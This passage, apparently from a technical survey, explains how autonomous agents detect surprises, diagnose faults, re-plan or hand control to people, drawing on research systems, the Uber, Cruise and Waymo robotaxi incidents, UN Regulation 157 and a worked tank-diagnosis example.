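3. It also requires the recovery paths to be identical for the first 1.5 seconds, the longest the slow model is supposed to take. They split only after that.
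4. After an alarm, it keeps the recovery paths available for what remains of the 1.5 seconds. The drone usually slows down as a result.
5. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its normal path or takes the recovery path that the model has chosen.

Sinha and colleagues prove that a drone controlled this way never breaks its safety limits and reaches the chosen site within about four seconds of the alarm. The proof assumes that at least one recovery path exists at the start, that the model of the drone's motion is correct, and that the answer arrives on time.

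In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the site the language model had chosen. A controller that planned recovery paths in advance but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. These figures are strong evidence that the controller must allow for the delay, but they don't measure whether the language model chose the right site.

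A separate test measured the slow model's judgement on unusual scenes that an air taxi might meet. GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it caught only 65% of the dangerous scenes. But reasoning takes time, as Sinha and colleagues found when they timed each part of the system from a computer suitable for a drone:

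| Component | Average time |
|---|---|
| Planning all the paths | 0.023 s |
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 s |
| Larger embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 s |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning, over the internet | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, over the internet | 18.88 s |

The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. The simulated drone, which averaged about 2.5 m/s, would travel less than 4 metres in that time but 47 metres in 18.88 seconds. The guarantee would still hold with a longer allowance only if the drone could find recovery paths that stay together for that long. A drone can hover while it waits, but a van on a motorway has no equivalent. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their real drone. It correctly had the drone land as planned when a keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and sent it elsewhere when another drone was on the landing site.

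The fast detector has a similar trade-off. In simulated driving scenes, the small embedding model caught 69% of anomalies and the larger one 95%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The tests used correct descriptions of the objects in each scene, so these results exclude errors by the camera system. A detector that worked directly on images also did well at first, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% on routes it had not seen, because it reacted to unfamiliar scenery.

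AESOP dates from 2024, and newer models will have different delays and error rates. Sinha and colleagues left open what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, FORTRESS, that avoids waiting for the answer. During normal operation, a slow model suggests fallback goals and possible dangers, so a fast planner can react to an alarm immediately. However, the response depends on what the slow model anticipated.

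### Checking whether a surprise matters to the plan

After the immediate danger has passed, the agent has to decide whether its old plan will still work. If each step is stored with the conditions that the rest of the plan depends on, as in PLANEX's kernels, the agent can decide this without planning again. It only has to check whether the surprise broke any of those conditions.

The van has 30 minutes for its trip. At the halfway point, it needs 9 more minutes on average, so the condition at that point is that at least 9 minutes remain. If the first half takes 15 minutes instead of 9, the van has 15 minutes left and can ignore the delay. If the first half takes 22 minutes, the van has only 8 left and needs a new plan. A road closure behind the van doesn't break any condition, however unusual it is.

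A plan can still work but no longer be the best one. A new bridge might cut the trip to 10 minutes while every condition for reaching the shop by the old route still holds. To notice the faster route, the van must also store why it chose the old one, for example that every alternative takes longer than 18 minutes. *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) attaches such reasons to plans as conditions to check. In its tests on simulated failures, checking these conditions was much faster than replanning after every discrepancy.

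When a condition fails, the agent can repair the old plan or discard it. Repair is a good option if the failure affects only one step. For example, if the van finds the shop's gate locked, it can add a phone call and keep the rest of its plan. But if a city lowers every speed limit, the van's estimates for all its routes are wrong, so it should make a new plan.

Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing an old plan is not guaranteed to take less work than making a new one, and that preserving as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than starting again. These are worst-case results, and experiments have been more favourable to repair. *Plan Stability: Replanning versus Plan Repair* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) found that repair kept plans closer to the originals and could also be faster. Staying close to the original is valuable when other people or machines have planned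 around it, for example when the shop's staff expect the van at a certain time.

### Diagnosis and re-planning on a spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA tested the Remote Agent program on Deep Space 1, a probe far from Earth. Its planner produced sequences of activities, an executive carried them out, and a diagnosis system called Livingstone inferred the condition of the hardware. Livingstone's model listed the possible modes of each component, such as a valve that is open, closed or stuck, and the readings each mode should produce. When the actual readings contradicted the expected ones, Livingstone searched for the most probable combination of modes that explained all the actual readings.

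Suppose the executive sends a command to switch off the camera, but the readings show that it is still on. Perhaps 1% of commands get lost, and the switch is stuck with probability 0.1%. A lost command is then ten times as likely as a stuck switch, so the executive should send the command again. If the camera still stays on, either both commands were lost, with probability 0.01%, or the switch is stuck. The stuck switch is now ten times as likely, so a third attempt is unlikely to help.

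The mission team tested this chain by feeding false readings to Remote Agent, and Livingstone's diagnosis determined how much of the plan had to change. When a simulated fault left a camera switch stuck on and attempts to turn the camera off failed, the planner made a new plan that allowed for the camera staying on. Other faults needed only a local repair. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, and when a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, it switched to a way of steering that did not use that thruster.

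The experiment shows that the steps from diagnosis to a new plan can work in flight, but it tested them on simulated faults that engineers had chosen in advance. The program did not handle a real fault that occurred during the experiment, a timing error in the executive's own software that left the executive waiting indefinitely. Engineers on the ground noticed because the ion engine had not shut down on schedule. Livingstone's model described the spacecraft's hardware, so it did not include the possibility that the executive had stopped. The team completed the remaining tests later that week.

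### Repairing the model and resuming the plan

Livingstone could diagnose only the failures that its designers had described. An agent that meets a new rule has to revise its model, and researchers often study this in small simulated worlds whose rules they can change without warning. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent built for such worlds. It combines a neural-network policy with a list of explicit rules. Each rule gives the effect of an action in a range of situations, for example that using the yellow key at a locked door unlocks it.

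WorldCloner stops learning once its policy works well. It resumes if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions from the same situation keep failing on consecutive visits. Two failures are good evidence of a change in a deterministic environment, but a lock that normally sticks on 20% of attempts will stick both times in 4% of pairs of attempts.

The agent can correct a rule after a single observation. For example, if a rule predicts that a door will open and it doesn't, the agent narrows or deletes the rule. It then uses the corrected rules to simulate further experience and retrains its policy on 60% real and 40% simulated data. With more simulated data, the agent did not fully recover its earlier performance.

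Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard learning method without a world model, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely in simulation. The table shows how many real steps each agent took to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
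| Lava on a short cut becomes harmless | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Lava on a short cut becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner took fewer steps than PPO in all three cases. DreamerV2 was faster than WorldCloner with the new key and about as fast when the lava became deadly, but it needed more than 200 times as many policy updates in both cases. Results varied widely between runs, and three runs are too few for precise comparisons.

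WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but learning how to act on the correction can take around a million steps. When the yellow key stops working, for example, the agent still has to find out that the blue one works. When lava becomes harmless, the old route still reaches the goal and no rule on that route fails, so the agent has little reason to look for another. PPO and WorldCloner both took more than 25,000 steps to react to this change, and DreamerV2 never tried the lava again. An agent that checks only the predictions along its chosen route will be slow to find a better route.

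*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) shortens the search by keeping most of the original plan. The agent starts with a STRIPS-like plan, and if an action's expected effects don't appear, it learns a replacement for that action by trial and error. The researchers tested this on a task inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent has to collect wood and rubber and turn them into a pogo stick.

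The replacement only has to reach a state from which the rest of the plan can continue, which earns the agent a reward of 1,000. The agent loses 350 points if it produces the right effects but has made the final goal impossible, for example by using up its materials, and 1 point for every other step. While exploring, it favours the failed action and any newly available actions. In one test, it learned to stand one square away from a new kind of tree, place a tap between itself and the tree, and extract the rubber. That solution caused a later action to fail, so the agent had to learn a second replacement.

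The next table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with an agent that transferred its entire earlier policy to the changed world and continued training. The percentages are success rates after adaptation.

| Change | RAPid-Learn | Transferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking trees now requires an axe | 2,350 steps, 95% | 98,000 steps, 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire | 8,610 steps, 98% | 167,000 steps, 90% |
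| Easier versions of both changes | 4,020 steps, 97% | 176,000 steps, 93% |
| Trees give planks instead of logs | 6,820 steps, 86% | 68,600 steps, 93% |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 steps, 95% | Did not learn the task |

In the four cases where both agents adapted, RAPid-Learn needed 10 to 44 times fewer steps than the other agent. It was less reliable in the fourth case, although another version reached 96% there. Goel and colleagues tested the method only in a predictable, fully observable world that identified new objects and actions for the agent. The method also responds only when an action fails, so it would miss a shortcut.

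### When the best-paying action hides the change

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, as WorldCloner and RAPid-Learn both do. An agent that has learned the best policy for its old environment will normally keep following it until an alarm goes off. Banerjee and colleagues show that this can greatly reduce its reward, because the actions that earn the most reward may reveal little about whether the environment has changed.

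In one example, a shop decides each day how much stock to order. Each unit costs 1 to order and 5 to store, and each sale lost to an empty shelf costs, say, 100. Demand first follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two units a day, then changes at an unknown time to a uniform distribution with higher demand. Before the change, a small stock is cheapest. But the shop sees only what is left at the end of the day, so when the shelf is empty, it cannot tell whether customers wanted one more unit or ten. A larger stock would reveal more about demand but cost more to store.

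With room for 20 units, the Kullback–Leibler information is 2.56 per step under the cheapest policy and 8.45 under the most informative one. When false alarms are rare, the formula for detection delay implies that the cheapest policy would take about three times as long to detect the change.

Banerjee and colleagues therefore set two thresholds on the odds that demand has changed. Whenever the odds are below the lower threshold, the shop orders the cheapest amount. Between the two, it orders whichever amount will reveal the most, so it pays for extra information only when it has some reason to suspect a change. Once the odds pass the upper threshold, it adopts the best policy for the new demand.

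The table gives the average total cost in 1,000 simulations, each 1,000 steps long, with later costs discounted.

| Strategy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Knows exactly when demand changes | 4,057 |
| Two thresholds | 4,579 |
| Approximate planning under uncertainty | 4,688 |
| One threshold, always the cheapest policy before it | 4,980 |
| Random orders | 16,489 |

The shop with one threshold had costs 923 higher than if it had known when the change would happen. Adding a second threshold cut this extra cost by 43%, to 522. In a smaller shop, where the cheapest policy was already nearly as informative as any other, the reduction was 29%. These figures somewhat overstate how well both threshold strategies perform, because Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the lowest costs in this problem. The shop also knew what the new demand would look like. Banerjee and colleagues propose a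 version for unknown changes, in which the agent chooses the action that would be most informative in the worst case, but they give no results for it.

### Restarting the learning process

An agent that can't predict what the new environment will look like can discard what it has learned and start again. This removes misleading data but also knowledge that may still be correct, so the agent should restart only when something relevant has changed. Many methods need an estimate of how often changes occur. MASTER, which Wei and Luo introduced in 2021, became well known because it needs no such estimate and works with many learning algorithms. It runs copies of an algorithm over different lengths of time and restarts them if rewards are much higher or lower than expected.

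Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) found in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's alarms are too conservative to go off in any run of practical length. One of its two tests measures how far actual rewards fall short of expected rewards on average. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this shortfall cannot exceed 1, but the alarm threshold in a run of 100,000 steps is at least 11.5. Both tests can raise an alarm only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps.

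Simulations confirmed this on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. There were five options, and their averages changed at various times. Over 4,000 runs of 100,000 steps, MASTER never declared a change in any setting. It performed much like an algorithm that restarted at random on about one step in 20.

Dedicated change detectors did much better. When ten changes of 0.1 to 0.4 occurred at regular intervals, one detector declared an average of 8.3 changes per run and another declared 9. The detectors had more trouble with small changes. When the worst option became the best by only 0.005 to 0.05, the first detector declared an average of 1.2 of the ten changes. Even so, the agents that used detectors consistently earned more than MASTER. This result concerns MASTER's formulas and does not show that restarting is a bad idea.

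In 2025 the same group introduced DAL, which adds a change detector to bandit algorithms designed for a stable environment. They then extended the approach to tasks in which actions also affect the agent's future situation. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) also report an error in the proof of MASTER's performance guarantee. The proof assumes that a certain event has happened, but then uses a probability that doesn't take this assumption into account. They believe the error cannot be repaired, so MASTER's guarantee no longer stands.

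In most episodes, DARLING uses a standard algorithm to learn and act. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random and uses the results only to look for changes. For each combination of situation, action and time step, it monitors the average reward and the probability of each possible next situation. If it detects a change in any of these, it resets the learning algorithm and all its detection records at the end of the episode. Probing becomes more frequent with each restart, since frequent changes in the past suggest that more will follow.

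Always choosing the action with the highest reward can hide a change from the agent. Random probing solves this problem but lowers rewards during the probing episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated tasks over 50,000 episodes, with as many as 659 changes on average. It collected more reward than every competing method on all ten tasks, including methods that were given the frequency of changes, and it also did well under gradual drift.

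The theoretical guarantee holds only if changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every relevant situation often enough. Most of the experiments broke these conditions, so their good results do not follow from the proof. DARLING also cannot handle an unlimited set of actions, such as every possible steering angle. Random actions do no harm in a simulation, but a van in traffic would have to limit them to ones already known to be safe.

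## Road traffic: warning a person or stopping in time

An agent that falls back or re-plans stays in charge, but in a handover it passes the decision or the controls to a person, who may be watching a film or working in a remote office with other calls waiting. Researchers have timed hundreds of these handovers in driving simulators, and investigators or the companies involved have described several vehicle failures on public roads in detail.

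### What a driver has to do after a warning

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. At level 4, the car has to reach a safe state even if nobody takes over.

Suppose a level 3 car sounds a warning because it meets roadworks that are not on its map. The driver has to notice the warning, look up and understand what is wrong, decide whether to brake or steer, and then move their hands and feet to the controls. If the warning only makes the driver grab the wheel, they have done so without understanding the problem or deciding how to respond.

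Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. They measured from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times reported for different groups and conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have time check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care.

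Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of different factors on takeover time. Its baseline is an urgent situation in a level 3 car, with an audible warning, a driver looking at a fixed screen and no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows in the table changes one condition from this baseline.

| Condition | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
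| Warning also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver has to allow for other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Warning makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Drivers also take over faster with practice. In experiments that directly compared first and second takeovers, drivers were about a second faster the second time. Most of the studies tested each driver more than once, so their averages may underestimate how long a driver needs for a first takeover.

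The drivers who crash are the slowest to take over, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how slow they are. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 140 would need more than 7 seconds. If holding a phone raises the average to 3.6 seconds and the standard deviation grows in proportion, one driver in 27 would. The real proportions may be higher because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the averages leave out people who never responded, and nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. They decline to recommend a safe time allowance on this evidence. One earlier review they cite judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

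Some of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a more recent systematic review, therefore covers takeover performance as well as takeover time and the time available. It describes the same pattern in earlier work, with drivers generally taking over later but better when they have more time.

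### Ten seconds, then a stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep their lane without a driver's attention. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the version of January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. When the car can no longer continue on its own, the handover goes as follows:

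1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a visible signal together with a sound or a vibration. It also switches off films and other distractions on its own screens, though it has no control over a phone.
2. Within four seconds it must make the demand more insistent, and add a vibration or a jolt if it had not already used one.
3. Meanwhile it keeps driving. It may slow down but should not normally stop.
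4. If the driver has not responded, it begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, at the earliest ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².
5. It then stays where it is until a person drives it away.

The car may skip the wait if there is a severe failure, such as a loss of power. The regulation also indirectly addresses the driver's understanding. During a transition demand, a driver who takes hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. This check is not required if the driver overrides the system by steering or using the pedals.

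For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver early enough to finish the whole sequence before it gets there. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the prompt must start at least 524 metres ahead. A pallet falling off a lorry gives much less notice, so the regulation requires an *emergency manoeuvre*, in which the car itself brakes, as hard as it can if necessary, to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The ten seconds are therefore a minimum wait before the fallback, and the driver may have far less time before a hazard.

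The regulation also requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk most under the circumstances, which might be the hard shoulder or, if nothing better is available, its own lane. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre.

### Uber in Tempe: evidence lost at every new label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these timings:

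| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | A vehicle driving along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | Continued |
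| 2.5 | A bicycle riding along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Declared an emergency and held back its response |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. News reports from 2018, such as KQED's, place the detection about 6 seconds before the impact and the emergency about 1.3 seconds before it. Those figures come from the board's preliminary report, which the final report supersedes.

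The sensors worked, and the car tracked the woman until it hit her, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

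Each time the software mispredicted the woman's position, the error was evidence that its account of her was wrong. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test would have added these errors together, but Uber's software started over each time it gave her a new label. Several consecutive positions would have given her speed and direction, which were enough to show that she was crossing even if the software had not identified what she was.

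In an emergency, the car also waited one second before responding while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over sooner. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and most alarms are false when hazards are rare. After the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

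Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when it identified the emergency. If it had started braking then, within its own limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. Because it could not have avoided the collision, its rules would have required the gentle slowdown anyway. By the same calculation, braking within those limits from 2.5 seconds before impact would have stopped the car about 6 metres short of her, but at that moment the software classified her as a bicycle staying in the next lane. The lost history therefore looks more damaging than the delay, though each made the other worse because the late diagnosis left no time for a cautious response.

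Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, but the car gave her no signal when the suppression began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, while the shortest average response time in Zhang and colleagues' collection is 0.69 seconds. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its system switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

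Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. It also restored the second operator and Volvo's safety systems, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a correct alarm and a wrong diagnosis

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi slowed slightly, hit her and stopped. It correctly detected the collision but, as Cruise acknowledges in its own statement, misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her with it.

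The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car had detected. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car was trying to pull over to the kerb for safety, at 7.7 mph (12 km/h). After a frontal impact it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The woman had dropped out of view of the car's laser detection system. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them, as CGTN (2024) reports from the same analysis. The car did not need to move because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but its estimate of its own position was wrong. Exponent found no fault in the sensors and concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred.

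Pulling over was a sensible fallback for a light knock from the side, when whatever hit the car is probably beside it and a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again. After a frontal collision with a person, she may be under the car, and moving could drag her. The choice between stopping in the lane and pulling over should reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that staying in the lane carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a second crash as serious as dragging someone. Moving is then safer only if the probability that a person is under the car is below 0.1%. When a car has just detected a pedestrian landing in front of it and then lost track of her, the evidence does not support a probability that low.

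The threshold also implies that the car should have looked for evidence of where the pedestrian was. If it could account for the pedestrian, it did not need to establish which side the impact came from. An object's disappearance from view at the moment of a collision itself violates an expectation, and here it was more informative than the impact reading.

Cruise said it had updated its software to correct the underlying problems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Luu's condensed version of the investigators' report to Cruise's boards, the department complained, among other things, that the company had not disclosed the movement after the first impact.

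### Waymo in a blackout: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage peaked at 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them crowded the intersection outside his apartment.

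The cars had a correct rule for a dark signal, which is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's statement *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the wait for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. The statement gives no figures for how long the delays were or how many cars stopped.

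Suppose, for example, that the cars send 30 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 20. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 30 minutes for an answer. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the staff need another hour to catch up. On an ordinary day with 10 requests a minute, the same staff would be idle half the time, so no one could tell from that day's records that there were too few of them.

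Extra staff are expensive because they have to be available for a day that may come once in several years. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If half the cars in the example had been able to decide for themselves, requests would have come at 15 a minute and no lasting backlog would have formed.

The cars could have decided more for themselves if they had shared a diagnosis. A single signal may appear dark because its lamp is broken or the camera is faulty. But if one signal in 1,000 is out of order at any time and failures are independent, three particular neighbours will all be dark by chance only one time in a billion. Even a rare power cut is a far more likely explanation, and it would affect every other signal in the district. Waymo's main change follows this logic. The company announced an update that gives the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars can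 cross dark junctions "more decisively", and Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that the update was being rolled out. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and further training for firefighters and police.

A shared message helps only with the causes it covers, and the next surge in requests might follow a flood, an earthquake or a faulty map. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* identifies a more general weakness in how companies sort and assign requests once they exceed capacity. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so the order of the answers mattered. If the car at the front of a jam is 400th in the queue, answering the cars behind it first doesn't get them moving. The traffic jams that stopped cars create may also lead other cars to send requests.

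Smith also suggests that remote help could fail without any queue if the car loses its connection or rejects the remote worker's suggestions. He was speculating before Waymo had published its explanation, but a lost connection is a realistic concern, since the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo suspended its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services together with the Department of Motor Vehicles, said within days that it was looking into the stoppages. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, later sent the commission comments on behalf of San Francisco's fire, police and emergency departments. It described three events in which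 autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, and cautioned that the city's records cannot give a complete account. These comments are evidence from an affected party, not the commission's own findings.

### Detecting incidents from the road itself

Road operators also have to detect, diagnose and respond to problems, but across a whole network. Many motorways have sensors every few hundred metres that measure *occupancy*, the share of time a vehicle is above the sensor. When a crash blocks a lane, traffic builds up behind it and thins out beyond it. The California algorithm, which is a family of methods, checks for this pattern by comparing readings from neighbouring sensors.

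Suppose occupancy is 30% at one sensor and 8% at the next one downstream, where it was 15% two minutes ago. The method makes three checks:

- The difference between the sensors is large, at 22 percentage points.
- The difference is also large relative to the upstream reading, at 73%.
- The downstream reading has recently fallen, here by 47%.

The first two checks rule out ordinary heavy traffic, which raises both readings. The third helps rule out a permanent bottleneck, where the road always flows more freely beyond a certain point. A failed downstream sensor that reads zero would still pass all three.

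False alarms are a serious problem because the system runs so many tests. A network with 100 pairs of sensors that tests each pair every 30 seconds runs 288,000 tests a day. If one test in 1,000 gives a false alarm, the control room receives 288 false alarms a day. Requiring the pattern to persist for several tests reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real crashes.

An operator will therefore usually look at a camera before closing a lane or diverting traffic. Lowering the speed limit on the approach is easier to reverse and can come first. A diversion also relies on assumptions about the other road. If the operator sends 900 vehicles an hour down a street with room for 600 more, a queue there grows by 300 vehicles an hour, and the signals along it will need longer green phases. The operator then has to watch the sensors on both roads, because the diversion has changed the traffic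 that triggered the alarm.

### Should a car in doubt always stop and ask?

Stopping limits the damage a mistaken agent can do. Cruise's taxi had already stopped, and it would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed there until someone checked. Uber's car could have begun to slow when its software kept changing its classification of what lay ahead. Both cars acted on poorly supported diagnoses as if they were certain.

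In the blackout, however, caution caused harm. Suppose that human confirmation prevents one crash in every 10,000 crossings of a dark junction, and that a crash is as bad as 100,000 minutes of delay to other vehicles. Each confirmation is then worth 10 minutes of delay. A stopped car that holds up ten others causes that much delay in one minute. If the answer takes 30 minutes, the delay is 30 times what the confirmation is worth, even without counting a fire engine stuck behind the car.

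The number of cars that stop together also matters. Traffic can flow around one stationary taxi, but Axios raises the prospect of hundreds stopping at once after an earthquake, flood or fire. Safety tests of one car at a time would miss this problem, because each car's decision to wait may look reasonable. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has failed to reach a safe state. He would classify such a car as level 3, since it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble. He also calls for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

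A car can often ask for help without stopping first. Under Regulation 157, the car asks while it is still driving and has a fallback if no answer comes. A driverless taxi could likewise send its question as it approaches a dark junction, slow down to give the staff more time, and set a deadline. If the deadline passes, it could cross under the four-way-stop rule when the way is clear, or pull into a side street if it cannot tell whether the way is clear. The best fallback depends on what the car has just observed. After an unexplained impact, it should stay still, because any movement might injure someone beneath it. At a dark signal with a line of traffic behind it, waiting in the lane is often the worst option.

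## Industrial control: fault diagnosis and alarm floods

Stopping a chemical plant may not make it safe, because the material inside can go on heating and reacting after the pumps stop. The controller often has to keep working while it finds out what has failed, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong remedy. For example, when a sensor shows the level in a tank falling, the controller should pump in more liquid if the reading is correct, but doing so may overflow the tank if the sensor is faulty.

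### Telling a faulty sensor from a faulty tank

Suppose a pump feeds a tank that drains through an outlet at the bottom. The tank has an inflow meter, an outflow meter and a level sensor. Its floor covers 2 square metres, so each centimetre of depth holds 20 litres. The outlet passes 50 × √level litres per minute, with the level in metres. Normally 100 litres per minute flow in and out, and the level stays at 4 metres.

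These facts give three residuals, all close to zero when everything works:

- balance = 20 × rise − (inflow − outflow)
- outlet = outflow − 50 × √level
- level-only = 20 × rise − (inflow − 50 × √level)

Here "rise" is the change in the level reading, in centimetres per minute. The level-only residual equals the balance residual minus the outlet residual, so it adds no new data, but it is useful because it does not depend on the outflow meter.

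| Fault | Balance | Outlet | Level-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter misreads | Responds | – | Responds |
| Outflow meter misreads | Responds | Responds | – |
| Level sensor off by a constant amount | – | Responds | Responds |
| Tank leaks | Responds | – | Responds |
| Outlet partly blocked | – | Responds | Responds |

Suppose the outflow meter reads 80 while the other two instruments show their usual values. The balance residual is 0 − (100 − 80) = −20, the outlet residual is 80 − 100 = −20, and the level-only residual is zero. In the table, only a faulty outflow meter produces this pattern, so the controller should leave the pump alone.

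Now suppose both flow meters read 100 but the level starts to fall by 1 centimetre per minute. The balance residual is again −20, but this time the outlet residual is zero and the level-only residual is −20. Either the tank is leaking 20 litres per minute or the inflow meter reads 20 too high. Telling these apart requires evidence beyond the three instruments, such as the flow the pump should deliver at its current speed. An expected flow of 100 would suggest a leak, while 80 would suggest a faulty inflow meter.

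A partly blocked outlet and a misreading level sensor can also produce the same readings. If the level reads 4.84 metres and both flows are 100, the sensor may be reading 84 centimetres too high, or the outlet may be passing 9% less than it should at that level. The controller can distinguish the two faults by halving the inflow and waiting for the level to settle. The sensor will then read 1.84 metres if it is at fault and 1.21 metres if the outlet is.

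### Consistency-based diagnosis

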